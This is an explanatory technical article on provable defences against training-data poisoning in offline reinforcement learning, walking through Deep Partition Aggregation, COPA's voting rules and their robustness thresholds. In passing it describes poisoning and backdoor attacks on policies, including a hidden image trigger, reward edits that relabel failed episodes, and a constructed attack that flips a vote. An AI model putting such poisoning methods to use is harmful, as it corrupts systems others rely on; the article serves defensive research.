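# Certified robustness of offline-trained policies through dataset partitioning and aggregation

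## Offline reinforcement learning, data poisoning and robustness certificates

Partitioning and aggregation is a way of training decision-making software that provably limits how much someone can change its behaviour by tampering with a small part of the training data. The software learns a policy, a rule that picks an action for every situation, from a log of past behaviour. The method splits that log into separate parts, trains a policy on each part and lets the policies vote, so a few tampered records can change only a few votes. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the idea for image classifiers, and *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied it to policies. *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) obtained similar guarantees using differential privacy, which adds calibrated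 noise during training.

### Learning from a log

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards instead of from correct answers. Picture a delivery robot that has to cross a street. The *state* is what the robot perceives at one moment, say that it stands at the kerb and a car is near. The *action* is what it does next: wait or go. The *reward* is a number that follows each action, here −1 for a step of waiting, +10 for reaching the far side and −100 for a collision. Suppose the robot waits one step while the car passes and then crosses. The log of that episode holds two *transitions*, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state:

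- (kerb, car near), wait, −1, (kerb, road clear)
- (kerb, road clear), go, +10, (far side)

They form a *trajectory* when taken in order. The sum of the rewards, 9, is the *return*, which Wu and colleagues call cumulative reward. A policy assigns an action to each state, and the aim of learning is to find a policy with a high return.

In online reinforcement learning, the robot would find such a policy by trial and error, which would include collisions. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed log without further interaction with the environment, which makes it attractive in healthcare, driving and robotics, where experiments are costly or dangerous. Like supervised learning, it starts from a dataset, but Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out in *BAFFLE* that a supervised dataset pairs each input with the right output, while an offline log contains only what some earlier policy did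 and what reward followed. The algorithm has to work out which actions lead to high reward over the rest of the episode, so a false reward at one step can change what the policy does several steps earlier.

The people who train a policy often did not record the log themselves. Much of the appeal of offline training is that one party can collect and publish data for others to use. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 2,200 individual contributors had shared more than 16,000 robot datasets in a single format by September 2025. Many of these datasets contain human demonstrations for imitation, which needs no rewards, but logs with rewards are shared in the same way. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) describes a public collection of 3,718 real-robot episodes, 3,118 of them attempts by trained policies, most of which failed. Every frame has a reward field, which holds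 1.0 at the end of a successful episode and 0 everywhere else. Changing the final reward from 0 to 1.0 is therefore enough to mark a failed episode as a success in the training data.

### Poisoning, and how to count it

Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change what the trained system does. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that finds behaviour patterns that are rare in a log, such as the occasional turn among long stretches of straight driving, and alters the data to erase them. Changing 1 per cent of the data by 5 per cent in magnitude could cut the policy's performance by 90 per cent. Gong and colleagues planted a backdoor by modifying 10 per cent of the data, so that the policy behaved almost normally until a trigger appeared, such as a small white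 square in the camera image. A trigger lasting 20 time steps lowered performance by 47 to 65 per cent across four tasks.

Both attacks use a specific method, but the certification papers assume an attacker who can use any method and faces very few restrictions. This attacker knows the environment, the data and the training procedure, and may insert, delete or completely rewrite trajectories, with any contents. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) explain in *Abstract Gradient Training* that they assume this much knowledge because the guarantee is meant to hold in the worst case. Such a guarantee also covers real attackers, who will usually know less.

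The attacker cannot exceed a fixed budget, the *poisoning size* K. The threat model also assumes that the training code and the environment in which the policy later runs are not tampered with, and Wu and colleagues warn users not to rely on the guarantee where those conditions fail.

K is a number of trajectories, but the counting has a quirk. Take a log D with three of the robot's trajectories. In τ₁ it waits for the car and then crosses, as above. In τ₂ it crosses a clear road at once, for a return of 10. In τ₃ it steps out in front of a car, for a return of −100. Only τ₃ contains evidence that stepping out is a bad idea, so it is the natural target. Three possible attacks look like this:

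| Attack | Poisoned log | Trajectories found in only one of the two logs | Poisoning size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete τ₃ | τ₁, τ₂ | τ₃ | 1 |
| Insert τ₄, another collision, with a false reward of +10 | τ₁, τ₂, τ₃, τ₄ | τ₄ | 1 |
| Change the −100 in τ₃ to +10, which produces τ₃′ | τ₁, τ₂, τ₃′ | τ₃, τ₃′ | 2 |

The third column is the *symmetric difference* D ⊖ D̃, the set of items that appear in either the clean log D or the poisoned log D̃ but not both. Its size is the poisoning size. Levine and Feizi defined this count for images, treating an altered image as one removal and one insertion, and Wu and colleagues adopted it for trajectories. Changing one reward in a trajectory counts as 2, and so does rewriting the whole trajectory. The count suits a voting scheme because the altered trajectory may land in a different part of the log from the original and so affect two voters rather than one.

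Liu and colleagues count each insertion, deletion or alteration as one change, whereas COPA counts an alteration as two. With a budget of 10, an attacker who only alters trajectories can therefore alter ten in Liu and colleagues' paper but only five in COPA. This difference is easy to miss when both sets of results are plotted on the same axis.

Liu and colleagues count either poisoned trajectories or poisoned transitions, depending on when the attack happens. An attacker who interferes during data collection changes what happens next in the episode, so one intervention can affect all the later steps, and the trajectory is the sensible unit. If the attacker instead edits a finished log, they can change a single transition without affecting its neighbours, so Liu and colleagues define a separate budget in transitions for this case. COPA has no such budget, so an attacker who edits one transition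 in each of a thousand trajectories has a poisoning size of 2,000.

### Empirical defences and certificates

Gong and colleagues tried two common methods of detecting poisoning on their backdoored data. The average F1 scores (a measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 1) were between 0.07 and 0.34 on the four tasks. Further training on clean data barely weakened the backdoor. Zhou and colleagues also report that their changes evade existing detectors.

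Detectors are *empirical* defences, meaning that the evidence for them is that they have withstood the attacks people have tried. Some better detectors will no doubt catch these two attacks, but this kind of evidence has proved unreliable in neighbouring fields. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) recounts the best-known cases, which concern defences against manipulated inputs to a trained model. Of nine defences accepted at a single conference, seven broke under attacks tailored to them, and a later study of thirteen more had the same outcome. The original tests had not adequately accounted for attackers who adapt to the defence.

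A *certificate* is a proven statement about every attack within a stated poisoning size. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) give the usual definition for classifiers, which is that a classifier is robust at an input if its prediction stays the same under every corruption the threat model allows. Testing cannot establish this, because even one inserted trajectory can have endlessly many possible contents. The proof has to come from the structure of the training procedure. According to Rose and Oprea, the most popular such structure is an ensemble of separately trained models with a majority vote.

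Sosnin and colleagues call certificates *sound* but possibly *incomplete*, meaning that everything the method certifies is true, but it may fail to certify some true statements. A certificate for poisoning size 10 rules out every successful attack of size 10 or less, but does not imply that an attack of size 11 would succeed. The policy might withstand attacks of size 50 even if the proof technique is too coarse to show it. A low certified number can therefore reflect a fragile policy or a weak proof, and much of the theoretical work in this area aims to distinguish these cases.

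### Two guarantees for policies

M denotes the whole training procedure, including any voting. It turns the clean log D into the policy π = M(D) and the poisoned log D̃ into π̃ = M(D̃). Wu and colleagues define two properties one might want to prove about π̃.

**Per-state action stability.** At a given state s, the policy has a *tolerable poisoning threshold* K̄ if

π̃(s) = π(s) for every D̃ with |D ⊖ D̃| ≤ K̄.

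No attack of size K̄ or less changes the action at s. The threshold K̄ varies by state, and K̄ₜ denotes its value at step t of an episode. If a policy takes several recent states as input, s denotes the whole sequence.

**A return lower bound.** Let J(π) be the expected return of π over an episode of H steps. The number J̲_K is a return lower bound for poisoning size K if

J(π̃) ≥ J̲_K for every D̃ with |D ⊖ D̃| ≤ K.

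Liu and colleagues prove guarantees of the same two forms. Because their training is random, each guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is 0.001 in their experiments. Their J also averages over the randomness of training, whereas COPA's guarantees concern one specific policy.

The stability guarantee works in both directions, which is useful because trainers rarely know whether their log is clean. If a trainer computes a threshold of 5 at some state from a log that already contains poisoning of size 5 or less, the policy from the clean log would have taken the same action at that state. The return lower bound works in only one direction. When computed from an already poisoned log, it bounds how far further tampering could lower the return, but not how much the earlier tampering reduced it.

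For image classifiers, it is enough to certify that individual predictions are stable. Levine and Feizi give each test image a certificate, which is a number of changes to the training set that cannot alter the image's predicted label. Counting the correctly labelled images with large enough certificates gives a lower bound on accuracy under attack. If 600 of 1,000 test images have the correct label and a certificate of at least 10, no attack of size 10 can reduce accuracy on the test set below 60 per cent. This works because the images are fixed in advance, so a wrong label on one image does not change the next image.

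We can infer little about a policy's return from the share of steps at which its action is stable, because each action influences what the policy sees next. Suppose the robot's delivery round takes 1,000 steps and earns a return of 200, and the action is stable against poisoning of size 10 at 999 of them. At the remaining step a car is near, and a single inserted trajectory is enough to change "wait" to "go". The robot loses 100 points in the collision. It may also lose everything it would have earned afterwards, because it is now in states that the undisturbed round never reached and for which nobody has computed a threshold.

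Stability of the individual actions guarantees the return in one case, when the environment is deterministic, the starting state is fixed and *every* step of the clean episode has a threshold of at least K. The poisoned policy then takes the same first action, reaches the same second state, and so on to the end of the episode, so the return cannot change. This guarantee is limited by the lowest threshold in the episode, and a single evenly split vote in a thousand steps is enough to reduce it to zero.

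A guaranteed return does not imply stable actions either. An attacker might be able to switch the robot between two equally good crossings, which changes the action but not the return. More worryingly, a guaranteed return of 50 on a round that normally earns 200 leaves room for a collision. Wu and colleagues motivate per-state stability with a similar example, a car that must brake when it sees a pedestrian, where a decent total return would not make up for failing to brake. Users therefore need the stability guarantee if they care about particular moments and the return lower bound if they care about overall performance.

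### Test environments and learning algorithms

The experiments use a few standard tasks. Freeway is an Atari game in which the player crosses a road through traffic, and moving forward is the right action at most steps. Breakout, also an Atari game, has the player bounce a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, with frequent changes of direction. Highway is a driving simulator in which a car must react to the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, in episodes of 30 steps. Half Cheetah is a simulated running robot with continuous actions. Only Liu and colleagues use it, because COPA requires a finite set of actions.

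Four algorithms are used to train the policies. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate the return from each action, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. QR-DQN estimates the whole distribution of possible returns as a set of equally weighted points. C51 also estimates a distribution, but as probabilities over a fixed list of values. IQL (implicit Q-learning) learns its estimates without evaluating actions that are missing from the log, and Liu and colleagues use it for Half Cheetah.

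The logs differ greatly in size, even for the same game. Wu and colleagues train on 121,892 trajectories for Freeway and 209,049 for Breakout, while Liu and colleagues use 976 for Freeway, 3,648 for Breakout and 2,000 for Half Cheetah. Ten trajectories are about 0.008 per cent of the first Freeway log and 1 per cent of the second, so a certified percentage means little without the number of trajectories it represents.

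## From voting classifiers to voting policies, 2020 to 2022

Levine and Feizi designed Deep Partition Aggregation for image classifiers, and COPA uses almost all of the same mathematics. The argument is easier to follow for images because one prediction does not affect the next input.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

In 2020 the leading certified defence, by Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues, covered only flipped labels and worked only with linear classifiers. Levine and Feizi wanted a guarantee for deep networks that would hold even if an attacker inserted or deleted whole images. Their method trains many networks and makes sure that any one image can reach only one of them:

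1. Compute a *hash* of every training image, a whole number that depends on nothing but the image itself. Levine and Feizi simply add up the pixel values.
2. Divide the hash by u, the number of partitions, and put the image in the partition whose number equals the remainder. With 50 partitions, an image whose pixels add up to 26,143 goes into partition 43.
3. Train one classifier on each partition.
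4. Show each new image to all u classifiers and return the class with the most votes. In a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

Voting ensembles were an old idea, used mostly to improve accuracy. In *bagging*, the best-known kind, each classifier is trained on its own random sample of the data, so the same image can appear in many samples. A close relative of bagging usually recommends training each classifier on half of the data, which exposes about half of the classifiers to any single poisoned image. Splitting the data into disjoint partitions, with one classifier trained on each, limits that image to one classifier.

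Levine and Feizi used disjoint partitions instead of giving each classifier a small random subset. For 60,000 images, 50 labels per classifier and 200 flipped labels, they calculated that random subsets would expose 15.4 per cent of the classifiers to a flipped label, only slightly less than the maximum of 16.7 per cent for disjoint partitions. Random subsets would also need a very large ensemble, and their guarantee would hold only with high probability, whereas the guarantee for disjoint partitions has no failure probability.

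### The proof

Let c be the class that wins the vote at some input when training on the clean set D, and let n_c be its number of votes. An attacker replaces D with a poisoned set D̃ of poisoning size at most K. The proof traces how this change to the training data affects the vote.

Partition i differs between D and D̃ only if an inserted or deleted image hashes to i. Each image has exactly one hash, so at most K partitions differ.

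*From partitions to votes.* Training on identical data produces an identical classifier, which votes the same way. At most K votes differ.

The winning class c leads any rival class c′ by n_c − n_c′ votes. One changed vote can shrink this lead by at most two, which happens when it moves from c to c′, because c loses a vote and c′ gains one. If the vote moves from c to a third class, or from a third class to c′, the lead shrinks by one. K changed votes therefore shrink the lead by at most 2K.

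*From the margin to the threshold.* Class c survives against c′ if it keeps more votes, or the same number of votes and a lower class number. Write 1[c′ < c] for a term that equals 1 when c′ has the lower number, and so wins ties, and 0 otherwise. Then c is safe from every rival as long as n_c − n_c′ − 1[c′ < c] ≥ 2K for all c′. The largest whole number K that satisfies this is

K̄ = ⌊ ( n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of ( n_c′ + 1[c′ < c] ) ) / 2 ⌋,

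where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

This argument does not depend on what the poisoned images contain. It covers the worst case, in which every poisoned image lands in a different partition and changes that partition's vote from the winner to the runner-up. The guarantee therefore holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, but for the same reason the threshold may often be too low.

### Results on images

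Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (39,209 German traffic signs in 43 classes). In the table below, the median certified size is the poisoning size at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Partitions | Images per partition | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified size |
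|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | about 780 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |

These were the first certificates of this kind against insertions and deletions. On MNIST, a classifier trained on 20 digits is wrong half the time, but a vote among 3,000 such classifiers is right 93 per cent of the time. For half of the test images, the vote is guaranteed to stay correct after up to 509 insertions or deletions of training images.

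The results were much worse on CIFAR-10, where the median certificate covered nine images, or 0.018 per cent of the training set. Adding partitions made the certificate smaller, because each classifier then trained on fewer images and the votes were more scattered. With 1,000 partitions, the vote was right less than half the time even without an attack, so there was no median certificate to report.

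Levine and Feizi built a second version for attackers who can change only labels. The images remain trustworthy in this case, so all the classifiers can learn from them. This version certified a median of 645 flipped labels on MNIST and 392 on CIFAR-10, where the method of Rosenfeld and colleagues had reached fewer than 200 and 175. The gap between 392 and the first version's 9 on CIFAR-10 shows how much of the difficulty comes from training on small partitions. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) still describe partitioning and aggregation as the state of the art for certifying image classifiers against poisoning.

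### What the proof requires

The first two steps of the proof hold only if the trainer follows some rules that ordinary machine learning code tends to break.

A sample's partition must depend on that sample alone. Suppose a trainer assigns samples to partitions in turn, the first to partition 0, the second to partition 1 and so on. If an attacker deletes the first sample, every later sample moves to a different partition, so one deletion changes all the classifiers. Assigning samples by hash avoids this because deleting one sample doesn't change the hashes of the others. Levine and Feizi do assign sorted images in turn in their label-flipping version, where the attacker cannot change the images and so cannot change their order.

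The hash does not have to be secret, because the proof already assumes that an attacker can send each poisoned image to a partition of their choice. In practice, it matters that the partitions are roughly equal in size, since a classifier with too few samples loses more accuracy than one with extra samples gains. Levine and Feizi compared hashing with equal partitions in the label-flipping version, using 1,200 partitions of MNIST. Equal partitions raised the average classifier's accuracy from 78.64 to 80.77 per cent and the median certificate from 460 label flips to 485.

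Training must also be deterministic, so that the same partition always produces the same classifier. Neural network training normally starts from random weights and reads the data in random order, so two runs on identical data can produce classifiers that vote differently. Levine and Feizi sort the images within each partition before training and use the partition's number as the random seed, the number from which the computer generates all its random choices. Giving every partition the same seed also satisfies the proof, but it made the classifiers more likely to share mistakes. On MNIST with 1,200 partitions, it lowered the accuracy of the vote from 95.85 to 95.33 per cent.

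Finally, nothing computed from untrusted data may pass between partitions. This rule is easy to break by accident. The network code that Levine and Feizi borrowed rescaled every image by constants calculated from the entire training set, even when it trained on a small subset. Inserting one image would have slightly changed those constants, and therefore the input to every classifier. Each classifier would probably have changed very little, but the proof requires that an inserted image have no effect on classifiers trained on other partitions, so they recalculated the constants for each partition. Any other component that all the voters share, such as an image encoder trained on the same data, causes the same problem.

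### Why COPA hashes whole trajectories

Wu and colleagues presented COPA at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2022. It splits the log into u partitions, trains a subpolicy on each with an ordinary offline algorithm such as DQN, and has the subpolicies vote on the action at every state. The requirements are the same as for voting classifiers. DQN starts from random weights and samples transitions at random during training, so its seeds must also be fixed to make each subpolicy depend only on its partition.

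Extending the method from classifiers to policies required a new decision about what to hash. Hashing each transition separately would ruin the guarantee, even though it would give very even partitions and suit the many offline algorithms that learn from transitions in random order. An attacker who inserted a single bad episode of 1,000 transitions would put about 20 of them in each of 50 partitions, so all 50 subpolicies would learn from poisoned data.

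Gosch and colleagues make this precise in a general version of the theorem, which they developed for graphs, where data points depend on one another. Dependence between items is harmless, they show, as long as the value of one item never affects the partition of another. Let d be the largest number of partitions that one unit of poisoning can reach. The prediction is then stable if

d × (poisoning size) ≤ K̄,

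with K̄ calculated from the votes exactly as before. When COPA hashes whole trajectories, d is 1. With separately hashed transitions and long episodes, d is 50. As K̄ cannot exceed 25 with 50 voters, the condition fails for a poisoning size of 1 even when the vote is unanimous, and there is nothing left to certify.

Hashing transitions separately does little better than hashing whole trajectories, even against an attacker who edits individual transitions in a finished log. Replacing one transition is a change of size 2 whether transitions or trajectories are counted. When trajectories are counted, the attacker can also rewrite the rest of that trajectory without increasing the size of the change, so a trajectory-level certificate of the same size covers many more possible edits.

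The drawback is that there are fewer units to divide among the subpolicies. Wu and colleagues' Freeway log provides about 2,400 trajectories for each of 50 subpolicies, which is plenty, but a log of 1,000 trajectories would provide only 20 for each.

### COPA's hash functions

For the Atari games, Wu and colleagues add up the pixel values in all the frames of a trajectory and take the remainder after dividing by u. They use 30 or 50 partitions.

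Highway needs a different hash because its states are decimal numbers, the positions and velocities of the vehicles. A computer stores each number as 32 bits. Wu and colleagues split these into two 16-bit halves, read each half as a whole number and add the two. For example, 0.1 has the halves 15,820 and 52,429, which add up to 68,249. A trajectory's hash is the total of these sums over every entry of every state. Unlike adding decimals on a computer, adding whole numbers gives an exact result that does not depend on the order of addition. They also try 100 partitions for Highway.

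Neither hash includes the actions or the rewards. If an attacker changes the reward for a collision from −100 to +10, as in the earlier example, the altered trajectory stays in its original partition and affects one subpolicy rather than two. COPA still counts this as poisoning of size 2, so a threshold of 14 certifies seven altered trajectories. The same proof covers fourteen if the attacker changes only rewards and actions. Levine and Feizi make the equivalent point about flipped labels, which their pixel sum also ignores.

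### Voting on one state at a time

COPA's simplest voting rule is Per-State Partition Aggregation, or PARL. At a state s, let n_a(s) be the number of subpolicies that choose action a. The aggregated policy takes the action with the most votes, and in a tie the action that comes first in some fixed order. If a is the winner, the tolerable poisoning threshold at step t is

K̄ₜ = ⌊ ( n_a(sₜ) − max over a′ ≠ a of ( n_a′(sₜ) + 1[a′ < a] ) ) / 2 ⌋.

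This is Levine and Feizi's formula with actions in place of classes, and the proof is the same. (COPA also has two rules that add up votes over several recent steps.)

Suppose 50 subpolicies vote on a state in Freeway, where the possible actions are, in order, wait, forward and back. Forward gets 38 votes, wait gets 8 and back gets 4. Wait comes before forward and would win a tie, so it counts as 9:

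K̄ₜ = ⌊ (38 − 9) / 2 ⌋ = ⌊ 14.5 ⌋ = 14.

After the worst attack of size 14, forward still leads wait by 24 votes to 22. A fifteenth poisoned trajectory can tie the vote at 23 each, and the policy then waits because wait comes before forward in the tie-breaking order. If wait came after forward, forward would win the tie and the threshold would be 15. The tie-break term changes the threshold by at most one, but leaving it out would make some certificates false.

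A user can calculate the threshold just by counting the votes, while the policy is running and at any state it reaches, including states that are not in the log.

Wu and colleagues ran the policies for up to 1,000 steps in the Atari games and for the full 30 steps in Highway, and averaged the thresholds over all steps and 20 runs. For PARL the averages were:

| Environment | DQN, 30 subpolicies | DQN, 50 subpolicies | C51, 30 subpolicies | C51, 50 subpolicies |
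|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 9.90 | 16.78 | 9.57 | 16.82 |
| Highway | 4.38 | 7.16 | 4.97 | 7.95 |
| Breakout | 1.08 | 2.07 | 1.10 | 2.43 |

In Freeway the subpolicies mostly agree, since moving forward is nearly always right. In Breakout they are often close to evenly split. The average threshold there is near 1, so it could be 0 at many steps, where changing a single trajectory could change the action. Increasing the number of subpolicies from 30 to 50 raised the thresholds roughly in proportion, or slightly more than that in Breakout. Unlike the CIFAR-10 classifiers, these subpolicies did not disagree more when their partitions shrank, presumably because the logs are large.

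### The ceiling at half the number of voters

The threshold is highest when the vote is unanimous. With 50 subpolicies it is then 25, or 24 if some other action would win ties, and in general it cannot exceed u/2, where u is the number of subpolicies. This limit does not depend on the size of the log, so with ten times as many Freeway trajectories it would still be 25, and the certified share of the log would be a tenth as large. Wu and colleagues report that the largest thresholds amount to 0.02 per cent of the Freeway log and 0.01 per cent of the Breakout log.

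A larger log helps only indirectly, by supplying enough data to train a greater number of competent subpolicies. Levine and Feizi demonstrated an extreme case on the task of distinguishing the digits 1 and 7. They gave each of 13,007 classifiers a single label and certified every correctly classified image against 5,952 flipped labels, 45.8 per cent of the training set, with an accuracy of 95.5 per cent. One label was enough because the unlabelled images fell neatly into two clusters, and each classifier only had to learn which cluster was which digit. A single trajectory of Breakout, by contrast, is not enough to train a competent subpolicy.

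Gosch and colleagues found that partitioning can greatly reduce accuracy when only some of the data is labelled. On Cora-ML, a citation network, a model trained on all the available labels classified about 79 per cent of papers correctly. Splitting the labels into 80 partitions and taking a vote lowered accuracy to around 40 per cent, even though the vote could be certified against at most 40 changes.

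### In what sense the threshold is tight

Wu and colleagues prove that PARL's threshold is *tight* by building an attack of size K̄ₜ + 1 that can change the action.

In the vote of 38, 8 and 4, the threshold is 14. An attacker can target any 15 of the subpolicies that chose forward by creating one trajectory for each. Each trajectory has a single transition, which starts in the current state sₜ, takes the action wait, receives an enormous reward and leads to some next state. The attacker adjusts that next state until the trajectory hashes to the right partition. Suppose the learning algorithm looks up the most similar state in its partition and copies the action that earned the highest reward there. All 15 subpolicies then switch to wait, so the vote is 23 to 23, and wait wins the tie.

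The proof shows that no formula based only on the votes can give a stronger guarantee than this one and still hold for every learning algorithm. But it relies on a constructed algorithm for which one planted trajectory fully determines the action. Wu and colleagues' subpolicies are neural networks trained on thousands of trajectories, and a single short trajectory is unlikely to reliably determine their action at a given state. The true threshold for these subpolicies may be well above the certified one, and the tightness result does not show by how much.

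In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of the size of this gap for image classifiers. For every classifier in the ensemble, they calculate the smallest number of flipped labels that would change its vote to each other class, rather than assuming that one is enough. They then search for the set of vote changes that would overturn the ensemble's result with the fewest flipped labels.

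On CIFAR-10, the refined calculation certified a median of 219 flipped labels with only 10 partitions, where the vote count alone could never certify more than 5. With 1,000 partitions, the median was 173. Each classifier then had so few labels that one flip often changed its vote, and the refined calculation no longer improved on the vote count. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also found that a single model trained on all the data could have higher certified accuracy than the ensemble built from it, and they question whether heavy partitioning is necessary.

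These numbers come from a favourable setting. The attacker can only flip labels, and the main results are for infinitely wide networks, whose response to a flipped label has a known formula. Doing the same for COPA would require proving how many arbitrary trajectories it takes to change a DQN subpolicy's vote, which is much harder. I still expect most of the slack in COPA's per-state thresholds to come from the assumption about the learner, since the vote counting adds none.

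### When the log in hand is already poisoned

The stability guarantee also holds from a poisoned log to the clean one, because the symmetric difference between two logs does not depend on their order.

Suppose the vote of 38, 8 and 4 comes from a log of unknown history. If the poisoning has size 14 or less, at most 14 of the votes are wrong. In the worst case, all 14 would have gone to wait, and the clean vote would have been 24 for forward and 22 for wait, so the policy trained on the clean log would also have moved forward.

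A high threshold is not evidence that the log is clean, however. Suppose the clean log would have produced 26 votes for wait, 20 for forward and 4 for back, and an attacker inserted 18 trajectories that moved 18 votes from wait to forward. The trainer sees 38 votes for forward, 8 for wait and 4 for back, and calculates a threshold of 14, while the policy chooses forward, as the attacker wanted. The certificate is still true, since it covers poisoning up to size 14 and this attack had size 18, but the trainer could not detect the attack from the votes.

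The trainer therefore has to set the limit on tampering using knowledge of where the data came from. If a trainer trusts all of a log except 12 trajectories from an unknown contributor, a threshold of 14 is enough to show that the policy would take the same action at that state without them. Whether that action is good depends on the trusted trajectories and the learning algorithm.

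## Counting votes over several time steps

PARL counts only the votes at the current state, so its guarantee is weakest where the subpolicies disagree. Wu and colleagues were concerned that one wrong action at such a state could decide the episode. In the video game Pong, for example, moving the paddle the wrong way as the ball arrives loses the point, even if the policy was reliable while the ball was far away. They call a state a *bottleneck state* if the subpolicies split their votes there even though the best action is the same as at the preceding states. The votes may split because of poisoning or because the state is difficult.

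To fix this, they also count the votes from the last few steps. This relies on *temporal continuity*, the assumption that good actions change little from one step to the next. If almost all the subpolicies voted to move forward at the last three steps but are divided now, forward is probably still the right action, and adding the earlier votes gives it a larger lead.

Other papers define *critical states* by how much the choice of action matters, rather than by disagreement among subpolicies. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) calls a state critical if acting at random there would be much worse than acting optimally. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) measures how much the choice of action reduces the variance of the return, and counts the top tenth of states as critical. A state where subpolicies disagree need not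 be critical by these definitions. In Breakout, for instance, they can disagree when the ball is far away and the paddle has time to go either way. They can also all agree at a state where a mistake would be fatal.

Liu and colleagues assume the opposite of what motivated the remedy. They write that critical moments are typically those at which one action is strongly preferred, which would make the vote lopsided and PARL's threshold high. Neither group supports its view by measuring how much the choice of action matters at each state, so we don't know how often the vote is close in states where a mistake would do serious harm.

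### Fixed and flexible windows

Temporal Partition Aggregation (TPARL) adds up each action's votes over a fixed *window* of W steps, made up of the current state and the W − 1 states before it, and takes the action with the highest total. Near the start of an episode, when there are fewer than W states, it uses all of them. With W = 1, it is the same as PARL.

The trainer has to choose W in advance, and one length may not suit every state. Dynamic Temporal Partition Aggregation, or DPARL, therefore chooses the length anew at each step. It tries every window up to a maximum length W_max, calculates the average vote margin

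Δ = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / W

for each, and uses the window with the largest Δ.

Suppose the delivery robot is crossing a road, and all 50 subpolicies have voted "go" for several steps. A car appears, and 45 of them now vote "wait". The three rules respond differently:

- PARL counts 45 votes to 5 and waits.
- TPARL with W = 4 counts 155 votes for going and 45 for waiting, so the robot keeps going. If the votes stay at 45 to 5, it waits only at the third step with the car in view.
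- DPARL with W_max = 5 finds a margin of 40 at the current state and an average margin of 32 over five steps. It uses the current state alone and waits.

DPARL reacts in time only because the new vote is so one-sided. With 41 votes for waiting instead of 45, the margin for waiting at the current state would be 32, below the average margin of 33.6 for going over the five-step window. The robot would then continue into the path of the car.

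### How far one subpolicy can shrink the margin

As with PARL, an attack of size K reaches at most K subpolicies, but each of them now casts W votes within the window. Let a be the winning action and a′ a rival. Suppose that subpolicy i voted for a at xᵢ steps of the window and for a′ at yᵢ steps. The worst thing poisoning can do is to make it vote for a′ at every step. Action a then loses xᵢ votes and a′ gains W − yᵢ, so the margin shrinks by

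hᵢ = xᵢ + W − yᵢ.

An attacker does best by poisoning the subpolicies with the largest hᵢ. If we sort these values from largest to smallest and write them h⁽¹⁾, h⁽²⁾ and so on, then a is safe from a′ after p subpolicies have changed as long as

h⁽¹⁾ + … + h⁽ᵖ⁾ ≤ n_a − n_a′ − 1[a′ < a],

where n_a and n_a′ are the vote totals over the window and the last term is the tie-break from PARL's formula. TPARL's tolerable poisoning threshold is the largest p that satisfies this for every rival.

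Wu and colleagues illustrate the calculation with six subpolicies and two actions, a₁ and a₂, where a₁ wins ties. The current state is s₇, and the window covers the seven states from s₁ to s₇:

| Subpolicy | Votes from s₁ to s₇ | Votes for a₁ | Votes for a₂ | Possible shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, π₁ and π₂, each | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 7 | 0 | 7 + 7 − 0 = 14 |
| π₃ and π₄, each | 1 1 1 1 1 1 2 | 6 | 1 | 6 + 7 − 1 = 12 |
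| π₅ | 1 1 2 1 2 2 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 + 7 − 4 = 6 |

At s₇ alone, the vote is three to three. PARL chooses a₁ on the tie-break, but one changed vote would overturn that choice, so its threshold is 0. TPARL counts 36 votes for a₁ and 6 for a₂, a margin of 30. Poisoning two of the first three subpolicies shrinks this margin by 28, which leaves a₁ ahead. Poisoning all three would shrink it by 42 and put a₂ ahead, so TPARL's threshold is 2.

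A simpler method is to assume that every poisoned subpolicy shrinks the margin by 2W, the most any subpolicy could, and divide the margin by 2W. The answer here would still be 2, but in general this method weakens the guarantee. Wu and colleagues show this with three subpolicies and a window of five steps, in which every subpolicy votes for a₁ four times and then for a₂ once. The totals are 12 and 3, so the margin is 9. Since 2W is 10, the simpler method certifies nothing. But each subpolicy has only four votes that poisoning could switch from a₁ to a₂, so it can shrink the margin by at most 8, and the true threshold is 1.

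This example also shows a weakness of TPARL, which can certify an action that most or all subpolicies currently vote against. All three subpolicies vote for a₂ at the current state, but TPARL chooses and certifies a₁. Similarly, the robot keeps going when the car appears, even though only five of its 50 subpolicies still vote "go". Those five can each shrink the margin by 8 and the other 45 can each shrink it by 6, so with a margin of 110 the threshold is 16. No attack of that size could change the robot's decision to drive into the car's path. A certified action is stable but not necessarily good, and this difference matters more for a rule that can overrule 45 of its 50 subpolicies.

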